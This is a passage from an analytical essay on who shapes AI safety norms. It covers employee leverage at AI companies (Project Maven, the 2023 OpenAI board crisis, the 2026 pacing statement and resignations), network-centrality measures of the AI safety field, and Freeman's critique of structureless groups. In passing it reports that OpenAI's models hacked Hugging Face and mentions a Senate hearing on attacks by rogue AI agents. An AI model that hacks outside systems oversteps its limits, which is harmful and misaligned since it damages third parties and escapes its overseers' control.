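Arms control depended on two governments that owned the weapons and could count each other's missile sites by satellite. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not what the computers inside are training.

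## When staff and office holders disagree

AI researchers who have no power to stop a training run can still refuse to work on it, and if enough of them refuse, the people in charge may have to give way. Supporters of the office and network views disagree about who prevails in such conflicts, as well as about where norms come from. Supporters of the office view expect boards and chief executives to get their way, because staff who object can only complain or leave. Supporters of the network view reply that an order has no effect if nobody will carry it out. Supporters of the elite view expect staff to win only when rich or powerful people want the same outcome.

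### Exit, voice and bargaining power

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people put off leaving and complain for longer.

Exit can weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways kept giving poor service even though lorries were taking their business. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so managers no longer heard their complaints. An AI company may likewise become less careful if its most worried employees resign. But managers have little reason to listen to people who will never leave, so voice works best when the threat of exit is believable and most people have not yet acted on it.

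Hirschman also pointed out that nobody can fully escape something that affects everyone. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people the public schools educated. An employee who thinks AI might kill everyone is in a similar position, since resigning does not remove the danger. That gives the employee a reason to stay and argue, or to resign as publicly as possible.

The strength of a threat to resign depends on what leaving would cost the staff and the company. Suppose a contract will bring a company $10 million in profit, and fifty engineers threaten to resign over it. If each would cost $1 million to replace, the company loses money by going ahead if more than ten of them would actually leave. Staff therefore have more bargaining power when they are hard to replace. They also have more if another employer will pay them as much, and less if they would lose valuable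 shares by leaving.

### Belfield on activism by AI researchers

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, applied Hirschman's idea of voice to AI in *Activism by the AI Community*, which surveys campaigns between 2013 and 2019. He explained their successes by expert authority of the kind Haas described and by bargaining power, since employers could not easily replace the people complaining. Estimates of the number of AI specialists worldwide ran from about 22,000 to 300,000, and specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock.

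His best-known case is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google's involvement became public in March 2018, and in April about 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles. In October it withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud computing contract.

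The following month, 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day over the company's handling of sexual harassment. The walkout helped end compulsory arbitration for full-time staff. Staff at several companies also wrote open letters against working with American immigration agencies, but Belfield did not count these among the clear successes.

These cases help separate his two explanations. Knowing how to build AI gave nobody special authority on sexual harassment, so bargaining power explains the walkout better. In 2018 fifty researchers outside KAIST, a South Korean university, refused to collaborate with it because they thought it was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon promised not to develop such weapons. As outsiders the researchers could not strike, but the university wanted their collaboration and good opinion. Maven fits both explanations,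 because the protesters included people whom Google needed and whose technical judgement it respected.

Belfield added that staff can act as veto players, people who must agree before a change can happen. Even if the American government and the companies' managers both wanted AI research for autonomous weapons, they needed engineers willing to do it. This suggests staff will be better at blocking new projects than at making their employers do something new.

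He meant his cases as illustrations, so they do not show how often staff succeed. He also listed several weaknesses in their position. Few belonged to unions, and many had signed confidentiality agreements that could silence them even after they left. Two Google employees who opposed Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, called fighting one project at a time "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

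### What has changed since 2020

Google's managers later reversed part of the Maven settlement. In April 2024 the company dismissed dozens of employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it dropped the promise in its AI principles not to build weapons. Staff had won the argument over one contract, but executives could still rewrite the principles that came out of it.

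Belfield expected that a larger AI workforce might be less united. OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in late 2023 to about 4,500 in 2026. Companies have competed fiercely for a few star researchers, which gives those researchers more leverage, but other staff may be getting easier to replace. In June 2026 Anthropic argued in published research that its Claude models wrote most of the code it was adding to its own systems, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. If models can do an engineer's work, threatening to resign gives the engineer less leverage.

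Employees have gained some legal protection for speaking out about risks. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning the public, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. California's frontier AI law of 2025 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. It addresses part of their complaint, although legislators had many older whistle-blower laws to copy.

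### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board had clear legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman. A majority of directors was enough. When the board dismissed him, OpenAI (2023) described the non-profit it governed as the "overall governing body" for all the company's activities. Microsoft owned 49% of the for-profit subsidiary but had no seat on the board. The six directors were Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the outsiders Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

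On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman and make Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Murati had told directors of her doubts about Altman, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. She, Toner and Sutskever had begun keeping records of his conduct.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired, and the board announced it minutes later. According to Fortune (2023), the directors said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had hindered their work. Most of the management team learned of the dismissal from the announcement. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, also left.

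On Saturday 18 November, some employees considered resigning if Altman was not back by the end of the weekend, according to a Reuters timeline carried by RTÉ. The directors were reluctant to detail their reasons for removing Altman. At one meeting during the crisis, Murati and other executives gave the directors thirty minutes to explain themselves or resign, and threatened to leave if they did neither.

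On Sunday 19 November, Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.

On Monday 20 November, Nadella announced that he had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new research group at Microsoft. OpenAI's staff threatened to follow them unless every director resigned and the board reinstated both men. They wrote in their letter that Microsoft had promised a job to anyone who came, as quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati and Sutskever signed, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The board asked Dario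 Amodei to become CEO and merge OpenAI with Anthropic, but he declined.

On Tuesday 21 November, Microsoft's chief technology officer said publicly that the company would match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined it (Tech Brew, 2023). Late that evening, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return.

The staff did not get everything they demanded in their letter. Altman and Brockman lost their seats on the board, Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct, and D'Angelo stayed on as a director alongside two newcomers, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. But the two directors who had never changed sides, Toner and McCauley, had to leave. In March 2024, the new directors cleared Altman to stay.

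The employees were in an unusually strong bargaining position. If everyone who threatened to leave had done so, OpenAI would have had 23 people left, and Microsoft's offer meant they could leave without losing salary. They also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, thought this sale was almost certain to fail without him. She also understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the staff's letter, although she did not name the firm or her source. Some signatories were no doubt loyal to Altman or angry at the board's silence, and the signatures don't show which motive mattered most.

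The coalition that defeated the board consisted of employees, executives, investors and a commercial partner. It was informal, since none of its members had the legal power to reverse the dismissal. It was also distinct from the AI safety network, and the people closest to that network were on the losing side, as board members. Toner worked at a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded and had previously worked for Open Philanthropy itself, while McCauley had helped govern an effective altruist charity. The crisis therefore shows that an informal network can defeat formal office holders, but it is poor evidence that the safety network can.

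In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT, had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. She also said that two executives had told the directors about what they called psychological abuse. According to Toner, staff believed they had to choose between Altman's immediate return and the destruction of the company, and many feared retaliation if they did not support him. The same month, she and McCauley argued in The Economist that a company cannot be trusted to govern itself when doing so conflicts with profit.

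OpenAI's managers, in an internal memo quoted in *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, also by DeepLearning.AI, attributed the dispute to a breakdown in communication and said it had nothing to do with safety practices. The two accounts are closer than they seem. The directors had not dismissed Altman over a particular dangerous model, but a board needs reliable information from its chief executive to oversee safety.

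### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing this work. An early version of the page listed 1,171 signatories, and by 2 August Willison (2026) was quoting 1,324.

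Many of the signatories held senior positions. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Pachocki and Sutskever, who had taken opposite sides over Altman's dismissal, both signed. Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the statement, which later contributed to the claim that effective altruists had coordinated a slowdown campaign.

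The request was mild enough for people who disagreed to support it. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, noted that the drafters asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown and avoided spelling out the most extreme dangers. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found clear differences in the signatories' personal comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction.

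OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond. Altman said the industry might have to slow down so society could adapt.

Staff and management therefore mostly agreed. The obstacle was competition, which Anthropic had cited when it dropped its pledge to pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company may want everyone to slow down but loses ground if it does so alone. Staff can threaten to leave their own employer, but leaving puts no pressure on its competitors and may supply them with recruits. The signatories needed an office holder with authority over all the companies, which is a point in favour of the office view.

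The government the signatories appealed to had shown it could interrupt a release. Nolan reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. But President Trump dismissed talk of AI endangering humanity as a hoax. The accord he signed with technology companies in September relies on each company's own controls and auditors, whereas the signatories had asked for international tools.

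### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, and Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI resigned with public warnings in February. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September received far more attention. The Greek article *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* (Nikitas, 2026) listed him first among ten scientists who had resigned and issued warnings about AI.

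Coxon had little bargaining power, since he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and the company could presumably have replaced him. But he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. That made him harder to dismiss as someone promoting the company's stock, although he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he worried about what competition would make it do later.

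Coxon's case complicates Hirschman's account, in which people who leave usually stop being heard. He reached many more people by resigning than he could have by arguing inside the company. He also urged other employees to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Later that month Robert O'Callahan left Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already advancing too quickly. A few departures like these do not threaten a company's ability to operate, so any influence they had came through publicity.

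David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with new products, resigned around the start of October. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that rules and laws would not be enough, because the company's culture was at fault. He wanted AI developers to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection. OpenAI replied that it paused training or held back models when it needed to.

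According to Arab 48's *مسؤول تقارير السلامة يغادر "أوبن إيه آي" ويحذر من "ثقافة معتلة"* (2026), Robinson resigned a few days after OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers over leaks of sensitive information, and some months after its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. It is unclear whether the leaks concerned safety, but the dismissals reminded staff that managers can punish some ways of speaking out.

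### Effects on Congress and company policy

The effect on public attention is the easiest to measure. The pollster David Shor, whom thezvi quotes, found that the importance voters attached to AI had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, though AI still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *AISN #81* that chief executives' calls for a slowdown had added to the surge, so the poll does not measure Coxon's influence alone.

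Members of Congress also became more interested. Nate Soares, a longtime campaigner on AI risk, went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six came to ask him how much time was left and what they should do. A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing on attacks by rogue AI agents. The witnesses included Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024 and had advised Coxon before Coxon resigned. One senator asked whether Congress should make it illegal for AI to improve itself. Congress might well have held the hearing without Coxon, since it dealt with rogue agents and every senator seemed to know the details of the Hugging Face attack.

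No federal statute had followed by December. Some of the bills in Congress also predated his resignation.

Company policy changed more. By the end of November, OpenAI had paused training and shelved a model, while Anthropic had given outside evaluators more access and delayed its next training run. But regulators had opened investigations in the same months, and the companies had also had incidents of their own. Nobody has published an internal document in which an executive gives staff resignations as the reason for any of these decisions.

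Kokotajlo doubted that the executives' response was what the protesters had wanted. He told the Associated Press, in a story the Los Angeles Times ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, that all the companies' talk was dissipating political will that could have led to something useful. If he is right, staff put the issue on the agenda, but their employers chose the remedy.

### Can staff win without executives or investors?

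The 2023 crisis and the 2026 statement both fit the theory that staff win only when executives or investors agree with them. Microsoft and the venture capitalists wanted Altman back, and Amodei himself signed the call for pacing, so staff did not have to overcome the people with the most money in either case.

Project Maven is the best counterexample, because Google's managers wanted the contract and gave it up. But press reports put its initial value at only about $9 million, in a year when Google's parent company took in more than $130 billion. Some executives expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, still a tiny share of revenue. JEDI was worth up to $10 billion, but when Google withdrew, it said it also lacked some of the required government certifications, so it may have been giving up a contract it was unlikely to win. Dragonfly might have opened the Chinese market, and Google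 had abandoned it by 2019, but American politicians as well as staff had attacked the project.

In early 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI called for limits on military uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating for military work at the time, on terms that Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI soon reached an agreement with the Pentagon and said it included similar limits. Staff did not stop the deal, though they may have influenced its terms.

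OpenAI's costly decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks like a more promising example. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken* reported that the decision came after researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. But testing the model was these researchers' job, and there is no public evidence that executives wanted to release it over their objections, so the company may have been following its employees' advice rather than giving in to them.

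Former employees have had some success by appealing to an office outside the company. In 2025 a group of them asked California's attorney general to stop OpenAI from taking control away from its non-profit parent. OpenAI told Fortune that any changes would strengthen the non-profit. Weeks later, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. The decision went against what some investors wanted, but the former staff had no power over the company without the two officials.

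A clearer test would need a case where staff opposed a profitable decision. Suppose a company planned to release a very profitable model, its executives and main investors supported the release, and no regulator or recent accident gave it a reason to cancel. If a large group of researchers threatened to resign and the company cancelled the release, the theory that staff depend on executives or investors would have failed. If the company released the model and accepted the departures, the theory would be stronger. The test would also need records of the executives' discussions, to show whether they cancelled because of the threat or because the researchers persuaded them that the model was dangerous.

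Such a conflict may become more or less likely as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares to the public. Employees who are waiting to sell their shares have a strong reason to avoid anything that would lower the price. Once they have sold, many could afford to resign.

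## Measuring who holds the AI safety network together

AI safety researchers often have friends and former colleagues at several companies, universities and government bodies, but observers disagree about what kind of network these ties form. Mills's theory would predict a single elite whose members know one another and fill the important posts. Ahmed and her colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, described one coherent epistemic community. Others see separate groups that rarely work together. Or the field may depend on a few brokers, people who connect groups that would otherwise have little contact.

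These accounts predict different patterns of ties. In a single elite, the best-connected people would mostly have ties to one another. Separate groups would have many ties within them and few between them. If brokers hold the field together, a few people would lie on most of the routes between groups. A map of ties can help distinguish these patterns, but Dahl's objection still applies, because no map shows whether well-connected people got their way.

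### Degree, betweenness and structural holes

The simplest measure of someone's position in a network is degree, the number of ties they have. A person with a high degree can hear from many people, but if those people all know one another, they will mostly pass on the same news.

Betweenness centrality, which the sociologist Linton Freeman set out in 1977, measures how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others. For a person v, the formula is:

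betweenness(v) = Σ σ(s, t | v) / σ(s, t)

Here σ(s, t) is the number of shortest paths between two other people, s and t, and σ(s, t | v) is the number of those paths that pass through v. The sum covers every pair that does not include v. Dividing the sum by the number of such pairs, which is (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 in a network of n people, gives a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose that A, B and C all know one another, and so do E, F and G. D knows only C and E, and there are no other ties. The six people other than D form 15 pairs. Anything that passes from A, B or C to E, F or G must go through D, so D lies on the shortest path for nine pairs and scores 0.60. C lies on the shortest path between A or B and any of D, E, F or G, which is eight of the 15 pairs that exclude C, or 0.53, while A lies on none and scores 0.

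Ronald Burt, another sociologist, explained in *Structural Holes* (1992) why D's position might be valuable. A structural hole is a gap between people who could be useful to each other but have no tie. Someone who spans the gap hears from both sides, can choose what to pass on, and can combine ideas that neither side had put together.

Burt used a measure called constraint to show how much a person lacks such opportunities. For each contact, he took the share of the person's ties that go to that contact, added the indirect share that reaches the contact through mutual acquaintances, and squared the total. Constraint is the sum of these squares. D's two contacts do not know each other, so D's constraint is (1/2)² + (1/2)², or 0.50. A's two contacts do know each other, which raises A's constraint to about 1.01.

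| Person | Ties | Betweenness | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| C, E | 3 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| A, B, F, G | 2 | 0 | 1.01 |

D has only two ties, as many as A, but comes out best on both of the other measures.

Now suppose that A chairs a committee that must approve any rule the two groups want to share. A's betweenness is still zero, yet A can block a proposal that D has spent months carrying between the groups. D still influences which proposals reach the committee and what each group believes the other wants. Betweenness treats ties as channels through which things flow, so it doesn't capture A's veto. To include the power of A's office, a researcher would have to record separately who can approve, fund or dismiss whom.

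Burt's own research illustrates this limit. In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004), he studied 673 managers who ran the supply chain of an American electronics company. Senior executives gave higher ratings to the ideas of managers who spanned structural holes, but the company did little to spread or use those ideas.

Betweenness also depends heavily on having a complete map. If B and F became friends, D's score would fall from 0.60 to 0.13, even though D would keep every existing friend. D would still lie on the only shortest path between C and E, but on just one of the two shortest paths between A and E and one of the two between C and G, which gives a score of (1 + ½ + ½)/15, or 0.13. A researcher who missed the friendship between B and F would still score D at 0.60 and overestimate how much the network depends on D.

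### Rank, position and knowledge in a small firm

David Krackhardt's *Assessing the Political Landscape* (1990) compared formal rank, position in the informal network, and accurate knowledge of that network as possible sources of power in a firm with 36 employees. He asked employees who went to whom for advice and who was friends with whom, including ties that didn't involve them. Mistakes were inevitable, since 36 people have 1,260 possible advice ties (A may consult B without B consulting A). Krackhardt counted a tie as real if both people confirmed it, and scored each employee's answers against the real ties. Employees also rated one another's power.

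Krackhardt found that the people who best understood the advice network had a reputation for being more powerful, even after he controlled for their rank and their own position in the network. Accurate knowledge of friendships made no such difference. Someone who knows whose advice a sceptical colleague trusts can approach that person first, an advantage that would not show up in an organisation chart or a count of ties.

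The study covered one small firm at one time, so it could also be that powerful people learn more because others confide in them. It also measured reputation, which Dahl thought a poor guide to who gets their way. Kilduff and Krackhardt (2008), in *Effects of Network Accuracy on Individuals' Perceived Power*, add that identifying powerful people does not show whether they act together or represent rival constituencies. Anyone who claims that AI safety has a single elite therefore needs evidence that its powerful people act together.

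Holding power may make people worse at perceiving the network. Labianca (2013) summarises two later studies. Casciaro found in 1998 that people in higher formal positions perceived both advice and friendship networks less accurately. Simpson, Markovsky and Steketee found in 2011 that people with more power made more errors when learning who influenced whom. These results are compatible with Krackhardt's, because accurate knowledge might help people gain influence and then matter less once they have it. OpenAI's directors may have had this problem in 2023, since they seem not to have foreseen how many employees would side with Altman.

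The kind of tie matters too. *Informal Networks* (Krackhardt and Hanson, 1993) describes a chief executive who picked a task force leader whom colleagues often consulted on technical questions but few trusted. The group made little headway until the executive appointed a more trusted colleague as joint leader. Most network research on AI safety maps only co-authorship ties.

### Co-authors of 200 AI safety papers

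In 2026 a group of social science doctoral students posted *What holds AI safety together* on LessWrong and asked readers to check their data. They had collected 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. They started with landmark papers, found more through forums, social media and searches for prominent researchers, and compared the result with four expert reading lists.

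Two authors have a tie if they wrote a paper together. To keep papers with many authors from dominating the network, the students weighted each tie by 1/√(n − 1), where n is the paper's number of authors. A tie from a two-author paper therefore counts as 1, while each tie from a 21-author paper, like the one by Shevlane and colleagues, would count as only 0.22. The 21-author paper would create 210 ties, however, so large papers still contribute much more in total.

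Over 95% of the authors belong to one connected component, meaning that a chain of co-authors links any two of them. This is evidence against wholly separate groups, although a sample that grows by following prominent researchers from paper to paper is likely to be connected anyway.

The students' main evidence for brokers comes from authors who gave different affiliations on different papers. These authors make up less than 10% of all authors but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Most had moved in mid-career, often between universities and companies, rather than from graduate school to a first job. The students concluded that a small group of such people holds the network together.

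Part of this result follows from how the measures work. An author with only one paper in the sample always has a betweenness of zero, because all of that author's co-authors have ties to one another. Such an author also can't have different affiliations on different papers. Both measures therefore pick out people who wrote at least two papers in the sample.

Judging by the percentages, this probably matters a great deal. Ten per cent of the authors is about 181 people. If they form more than 60% of the top group, that group can have at most about 300 members, whereas a quarter of the authors would be 454. Probably more than three-quarters of the authors scored zero, so "above the 75th percentile" meant having any betweenness at all. A fairer test would compare authors with the same number of papers and check whether those who had changed institutions scored higher.

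Among institutions, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities took most of the top places when ranked by eigenvector centrality, which gives an institution a high score if its partners also score highly. The companies ranked much lower because their researchers worked more with one another. The organisations that can stop a training run are therefore not the most central in the network.

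The students also calculated assortativity, which here measures whether institutions prefer partners of their own type, such as universities or companies. A score of 1 would mean that institutions worked only with their own type, and 0 would mean that type made no difference. The result was 0.087, which is good evidence against a sharp division between the sectors but does not fit well with the students' description of dense clusters of similar institutions. They called the field a "trading zone" in which institutions exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while remaining independent. Lists of authors can support the claim about knowledge, but they contain no information about money or legitimacy.

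Readers objected mostly to the sample. One pointed out that the training programme MATS had contributed to about 185 papers, and guessed that adding the papers listed by similar organisations would bring the total to between 400 and 500. Such programmes borrow mentors from universities and companies, and fellows may list their university as their affiliation, so universities may look more central than they are. Another reader noted that the sample reflected what a few forums and teachers regard as the canon. Around 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200 papers.

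The students agreed to test a larger sample eventually. They defended choosing papers by hand, saying that keywords would give a distorted picture of a scattered field and that "every purposive sample is opinionated". That is true, but a sample assembled partly by looking up well-known researchers will tend to show that they are central, so it is a poor test of whether the field has an elite.

### The gap between safety and ethics

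Roytburg and Miller, whose study first appeared in December 2025, chose their papers more systematically. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used 216 keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They classified authors as safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords in their papers, and analysed the 4,564 who had written at least two.

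The headline result is that 83.1% of collaborations took place within one field or the other. The figure was 73.5% for safety specialists and 68.2% for ethics specialists. These three percentages agree exactly if the calculation excludes ties involving anyone who had written on both subjects. But these mixed authors made up 51% of the 4,564 authors. The category is broad, since a single keyword from the other field was enough to qualify. Even so, the 83.1% seems to apply to specialists and not to the whole field.

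The evidence on brokers needs similar care. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors, and the top 5% lay on 88.1%. (The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the results concern authors.) Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random and repeated the calculation to find out how much of this concentration would arise anyway.

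With shuffled labels, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths. When the researchers instead rewired the ties at random but kept each author's number of ties, the top 1% lay on 38.3%. So the network relies on a few heavily connected authors, but it would do so almost as much if safety and ethics were not divided.

Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the fields extremely fragile. After they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero. But it also fell to zero in both randomised networks, so this result is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular. The distance between specialists is stronger evidence of separation. Only 16.9% of safety and ethics specialists could reach each other through five or fewer ties, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled, which is a real but modest gap.

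People who do not write papers together may still work on the same problems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analysed 3,550 papers and found that researchers in both fields worried about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints and blogs, so their map misses much of what safety researchers write for one another.

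The two co-authorship studies are better evidence for overlapping groups with some very well-connected members than for two isolated camps. They provide much less evidence about whether a single elite exists, because the funders, executives and officials who would belong to it seldom write research papers.

### Asking decision makers

Researchers can also ask powerful people how influence works. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues, 2025) draws on questionnaires from twelve decision makers in North America and Europe, including a senator, a civil servant and a senior rabbi. It offers hypotheses for others to test. One is that informal methods have more leverage because formal methods cannot keep pace with AI. Another is that informal influence "remains elitist and siloed".

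These hypotheses would support the network and elite views respectively, but twelve questionnaires are very weak evidence for either. The civil servant declined to answer most questions, and the rabbi had no concerns about AI in his work. Mackenzie and colleagues rated the role of informal governance bodies as "inconclusive" in their summary of the field. They did not claim statistical results and accepted that their findings might not generalise.

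The senator's answers still illustrate one way an office holder can handle expert advice. He said he could not consider every issue properly without help from interest groups, so he asks each group who disagrees with it and why. If he later discovers that a group left out a major objection, he discounts its views. An official who cannot judge a technical claim can use this method to get rival experts to expose one another's omissions, if such rivals exist and can reach the official.

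### What would measure influence over norms

Co-authorship has no direction, so it cannot show who persuaded whom. Most papers are also about technical results, not what developers ought to do. A map of co-authors would probably miss Christiano's part in the first frontier safety policies, because he is credited for it in the acknowledgements of a web page. *What holds AI safety together*, written by students, says that it studies the structure of collaboration "rather than influence".

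A survey could ask officials and executives whom they consulted before a particular decision, what they had intended to do beforehand, and whether the advice changed their minds. Researchers would not have to map the whole field first. Borgatti and Foster (2003), in *The Network Paradigm in Organizational Research*, describe combining network analysis with an ordinary survey by drawing a random sample of unrelated people from a large population and collecting each person's contacts. Faulty memory and vanity would distort some answers, so researchers would need to check them against emails or meeting records.

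Sudden departures offer another test. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied what happened to the collaborators of eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. Researchers studying norms could similarly check whether proposals stopped passing between two groups after a supposed broker left. Resignations and job moves are less useful than deaths, because people may leave when they see their influence already fading.

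The European code of practice may offer the best material for now. Three drafts appeared between November 2024 and March 2025, the final version followed that July, and nearly a thousand people and organisations took part. A researcher could record each participant's office and network position, then compare their written comments with the changes between drafts. If the text moved towards proposals from well-connected researchers who held no office in the process, and ignored similar proposals from people with fewer contacts, network position would be the likely reason. If it followed what the chairs had wanted from the start, their office would explain more. Bengio would still be hard to classify, because his standing among researchers helped to qualify him for the chair.

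## What happens where formal offices are few

The companies, charities and research groups in the AI safety movement have their own boards and chief executives, but the movement as a whole has no officers, assembly or constitution. Effective altruists relied on this when they denied running a campaign for a slowdown, arguing that a movement without a leader had nobody to give the orders. Sceptics reply that a group with few offices has as much hierarchy as any other, but that outsiders and newcomers find it harder to see. If the sceptics are right, leaving a norm to an informal network means leaving it to the network's unofficial leaders.

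### Freeman on groups without formal structure

*The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (Freeman, 1972) describes the American women's liberation movement, to which Jo Freeman belonged. Many of its groups refused on principle to have leaders or rules, in reaction to the hierarchies of ordinary society and of left-wing organisations. Most had begun as discussion groups in which women talked about their own lives. Freeman thought a loose form suited that purpose but caused trouble when the groups wanted to do more.

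She begins by arguing that every group has a structure. People who meet regularly differ in talent, temperament and background, so some come to have more say than others. A group can choose only whether to have a formal structure. If it decides against one, an informal structure develops anyway, and only a few members know how the group really makes decisions.

Those few are usually friends who take part in the same politics. They talk between meetings, listen to one another more attentively and consult one another before anything is settled. Freeman did not regard this as a conspiracy, since they would probably have been friends anyway. But a member's influence then depends more on what makes people friends, such as background, personality and free time, than on her ability or commitment. In many cities the women in the inner circle were married to men in the New Left, who had mailing lists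 and printing presses. Women with full-time jobs rarely had time to get to know the right people.

Journalists also create leaders. When a movement has not chosen a spokesperson, journalists who want to know its views turn to someone who has already attracted public attention. Freeman called this the "star" system. The stars usually said that they represented nobody, but other members resented them and sometimes attacked them so fiercely that the stars left or stopped feeling responsible to the movement.

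Members also cannot dismiss leaders they never appointed. As Freeman wrote of informal elites, "Their power was not given to them; it cannot be taken away." These leaders may behave responsibly, especially if they want to keep their influence, but the group has no way to make them.

Freeman thought unstructured movements were ineffective as well as unfair. Their ideas spread, but nobody could commit the movement to a plan, so formally organised bodies such as the National Organization for Women ended up setting national priorities. She made an exception for small groups with one specific task, similar backgrounds, constant communication and no indispensable specialists. Some AI research teams meet the first three conditions, but most would be set back by losing their best engineer.

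She proposed seven principles for groups that wanted structure without domination:

- give specific tasks to specific people by a democratic procedure;
- make those people answer to whoever chose them;
- spread authority among as many members as is reasonable;
- rotate jobs, but slowly enough for people to learn them;
- choose people for their ability, interest and sense of responsibility;
- share information widely and often;
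- give members equal access to the resources they need, including one another's skills.

Freeman expected friendship networks to survive these reforms. Formal rules would only keep these networks from having complete control and give other members a way to challenge them.

Cathy Levine replied to Freeman in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), published in the first issue of the journal Black Rose. She accused Freeman of recognising only one way to build a movement, the mass organisation with central control, and ignoring small groups that cooperate voluntarily. In a large organisation, she argued, members waste their energy on getting a hearing, and meetings reward whoever is most aggressive, articulate or charismatic, so more structure would not get rid of elites. In a small group whose members trust one another, she thought, people can notice that one person dominates while another stays silent,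 and learn to deal with it. She wanted the revolution built "on the model of friendships", which Freeman distrusted. Levine also thought that the movement lacked direction because it lacked a strategy, which rules would not supply.

Levine is persuasive about a group of eight people, where everyone can see who does the talking, but she offers much less on relations between groups. If twenty collectives want the same printing press or the same donor's money, somebody has to decide who gets it, and trust within each collective doesn't help. Freeman's argument is strongest for this kind of problem, which AI safety shares because it has many small organisations applying to a few funders.

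### Michels and the printers' union

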